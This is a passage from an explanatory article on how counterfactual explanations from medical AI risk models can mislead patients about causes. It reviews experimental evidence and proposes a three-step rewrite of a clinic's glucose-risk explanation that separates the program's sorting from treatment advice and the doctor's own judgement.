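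The group that read the explanations recommended the changes to Tom more strongly than either of the other groups, but they didn't think the factors predicted salary any better than the people who had seen only the prediction. The increase was fairly small and came from factors like the haircuts and the office plant. Recommendations for the degree and for a change between the public and private sectors barely changed, probably because people already believed that those mattered.

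In their second experiment, half of the 271 participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher salary doesn't necessarily cause it, and that the explanations describe those correlations too. They saw the note on its own page and again before the questions. Among people who had read the explanations, the note lowered the recommendations to about the level among people who had seen only the prediction. It made no significant difference in the other groups.

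The two experiments give good evidence that counterfactual explanations can mislead people about causes and that a warning can correct this, though they tested it only over a few minutes and with the salary of a fictional friend. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in subjects that people know less about, because the explanations most clearly changed beliefs about factors that people thought were only weakly linked to pay. Most patients probably know less about blood markers than about salaries, but nobody has repeated the experiment with diagnoses.

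Doctors can make the same mistake. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a hypothetical system that flags a patient's risk of sepsis and ranks low blood pressure as the leading factor. A doctor who uses that ranking to explain the illness can't correct the patient's misunderstanding, because the doctor shares it.

### Rewriting the sentence

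The clinic's shortest sentence, "If your glucose were 5.5, you would be at low risk", makes a claim about the patient's body that the search doesn't support. The first step is to make the program the subject:

> The program put you in its high-risk class because of your age, BMI and fasting glucose together. Your recorded glucose was 6.4. If the recorded value had been 5.5, with everything else the same, the program would have put you in its low-risk class.

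This version is true of the model, which is reason enough to use it, but there is no evidence that naming the program prevents false beliefs about causes. Tešić and Hahn's explanations named the AI system as the source of the prediction, and people still drew the wrong conclusion. The experiment had no version that left the system out, so naming it may help a little or not at all. This version also differs from theirs by beginning with a change to the record instead of a change to Tom, but the effect of that difference is untested.

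The "because" clause comes from the envelope experiment and gives the patient a reason that isn't her doing. The explanation includes her own reading so that she can spot a mistake. Readers seem to look for the real situation behind an "if" anyway. In an eye-tracking experiment that Byrne describes, people heard that if there had been roses in a shop, there would have been lilies. Within a few hundred milliseconds, they were looking at a picture of roses and lilies, both crossed out. A patient who hears "if it had said 5.5" will likewise want to know the actual reading.

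The second step is to say that the number is not a treatment goal:

> This describes how the program sorts records. The 5.5 figure isn't a treatment target, and the program doesn't show how much your risk of diabetes would fall if you lowered your glucose.

This step has the most direct support of the three, because it serves the same purpose as Tešić and Hahn's note. Their participants saw the note more than once, so a single line at the foot of a letter might have less effect. The note also lowered people's recommendations for almost all nine factors, without helping them distinguish a likely cause, such as a degree, from an unlikely one, such as an office plant. Lowering her glucose may well be good for the invented patient, and a general warning about correlation could discourage her from trying. The sentence therefore includes only the fact that the program doesn't measure the benefit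 of lowering it, and leaves open whether there is one.

If the doctor knows that the change won't help, the warning can be blunter. The doctor could tell the patient with the high blood marker, "Even if tablets made your marker normal, you would still have the illness." The runner experiment gives some reason to expect "even if" to work, since people thought the painkiller mattered less once they knew the alternative would have had the same result. No study has tested this wording on patients.

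The third step adds the uncertainty and what the doctor knows without the program:

> Glucose results vary from test to test, so even if your usual level came down to 5.5, nearly half of your tests would still put you in the high-risk class. Your 6.4 is below 7.0, the fasting level at which I would diagnose diabetes. I'd suggest losing some weight, based on trials in people with blood sugar like yours, not on the program.

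"Nearly half" is the 46% from the retest calculation, and 7.0 mmol/L is the 126 mg/dL in the American criteria. The trials must exist, and the doctor should be able to say what they found. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, similarly recommends telling patients how certain a result is and separating the program's estimate from the clinician's recommendation. It also calls for studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with an explanation and its uncertainty. Until someone runs these studies for counterfactual explanations, the third step is supported mostly by argument.

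There is some evidence that patients accept the separation. Schaffernak and colleagues (2026) found in experiments with written scenarios that people were more willing to accept a physician's use of AI when it supported the analysis instead of the decision, or when the physician visibly kept the decision. This doesn't show that patients understand the explanation better. Showing independence from the AI may also make a doctor look worse. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) reports that people in a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model saw the doctor as lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed. Patients might see a real doctor who says "the program and I disagree" the same way, though the experiment involved neither a real doctor nor a diagnosis.

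The third step is also only as reliable as the doctor's own judgement. Ankolekar points out that a clinician who has deferred to a program may present its conclusion as an independent one. The last two sentences of the rewritten text partly guard against this, because the doctor could have written both without seeing the program's output. Independent judgement can also be wrong, as some of the clinicians' ratings in the Canadian diabetes study were.

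The full text is more than ten times as long as the sentence it replaces, and that length is a drawback. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty with health information, and Tešić and Hahn warn that more complex explanations take longer to process and satisfy people less. A clinic could print the first two steps and leave the third to the conversation, where the doctor can answer questions. The doctor can also check whether the patient has understood by asking what would happen to her risk of diabetes if her glucose came down to 5.5. If she says she would be safe, the doctor needs to explain it again, even if she says the text was clear.
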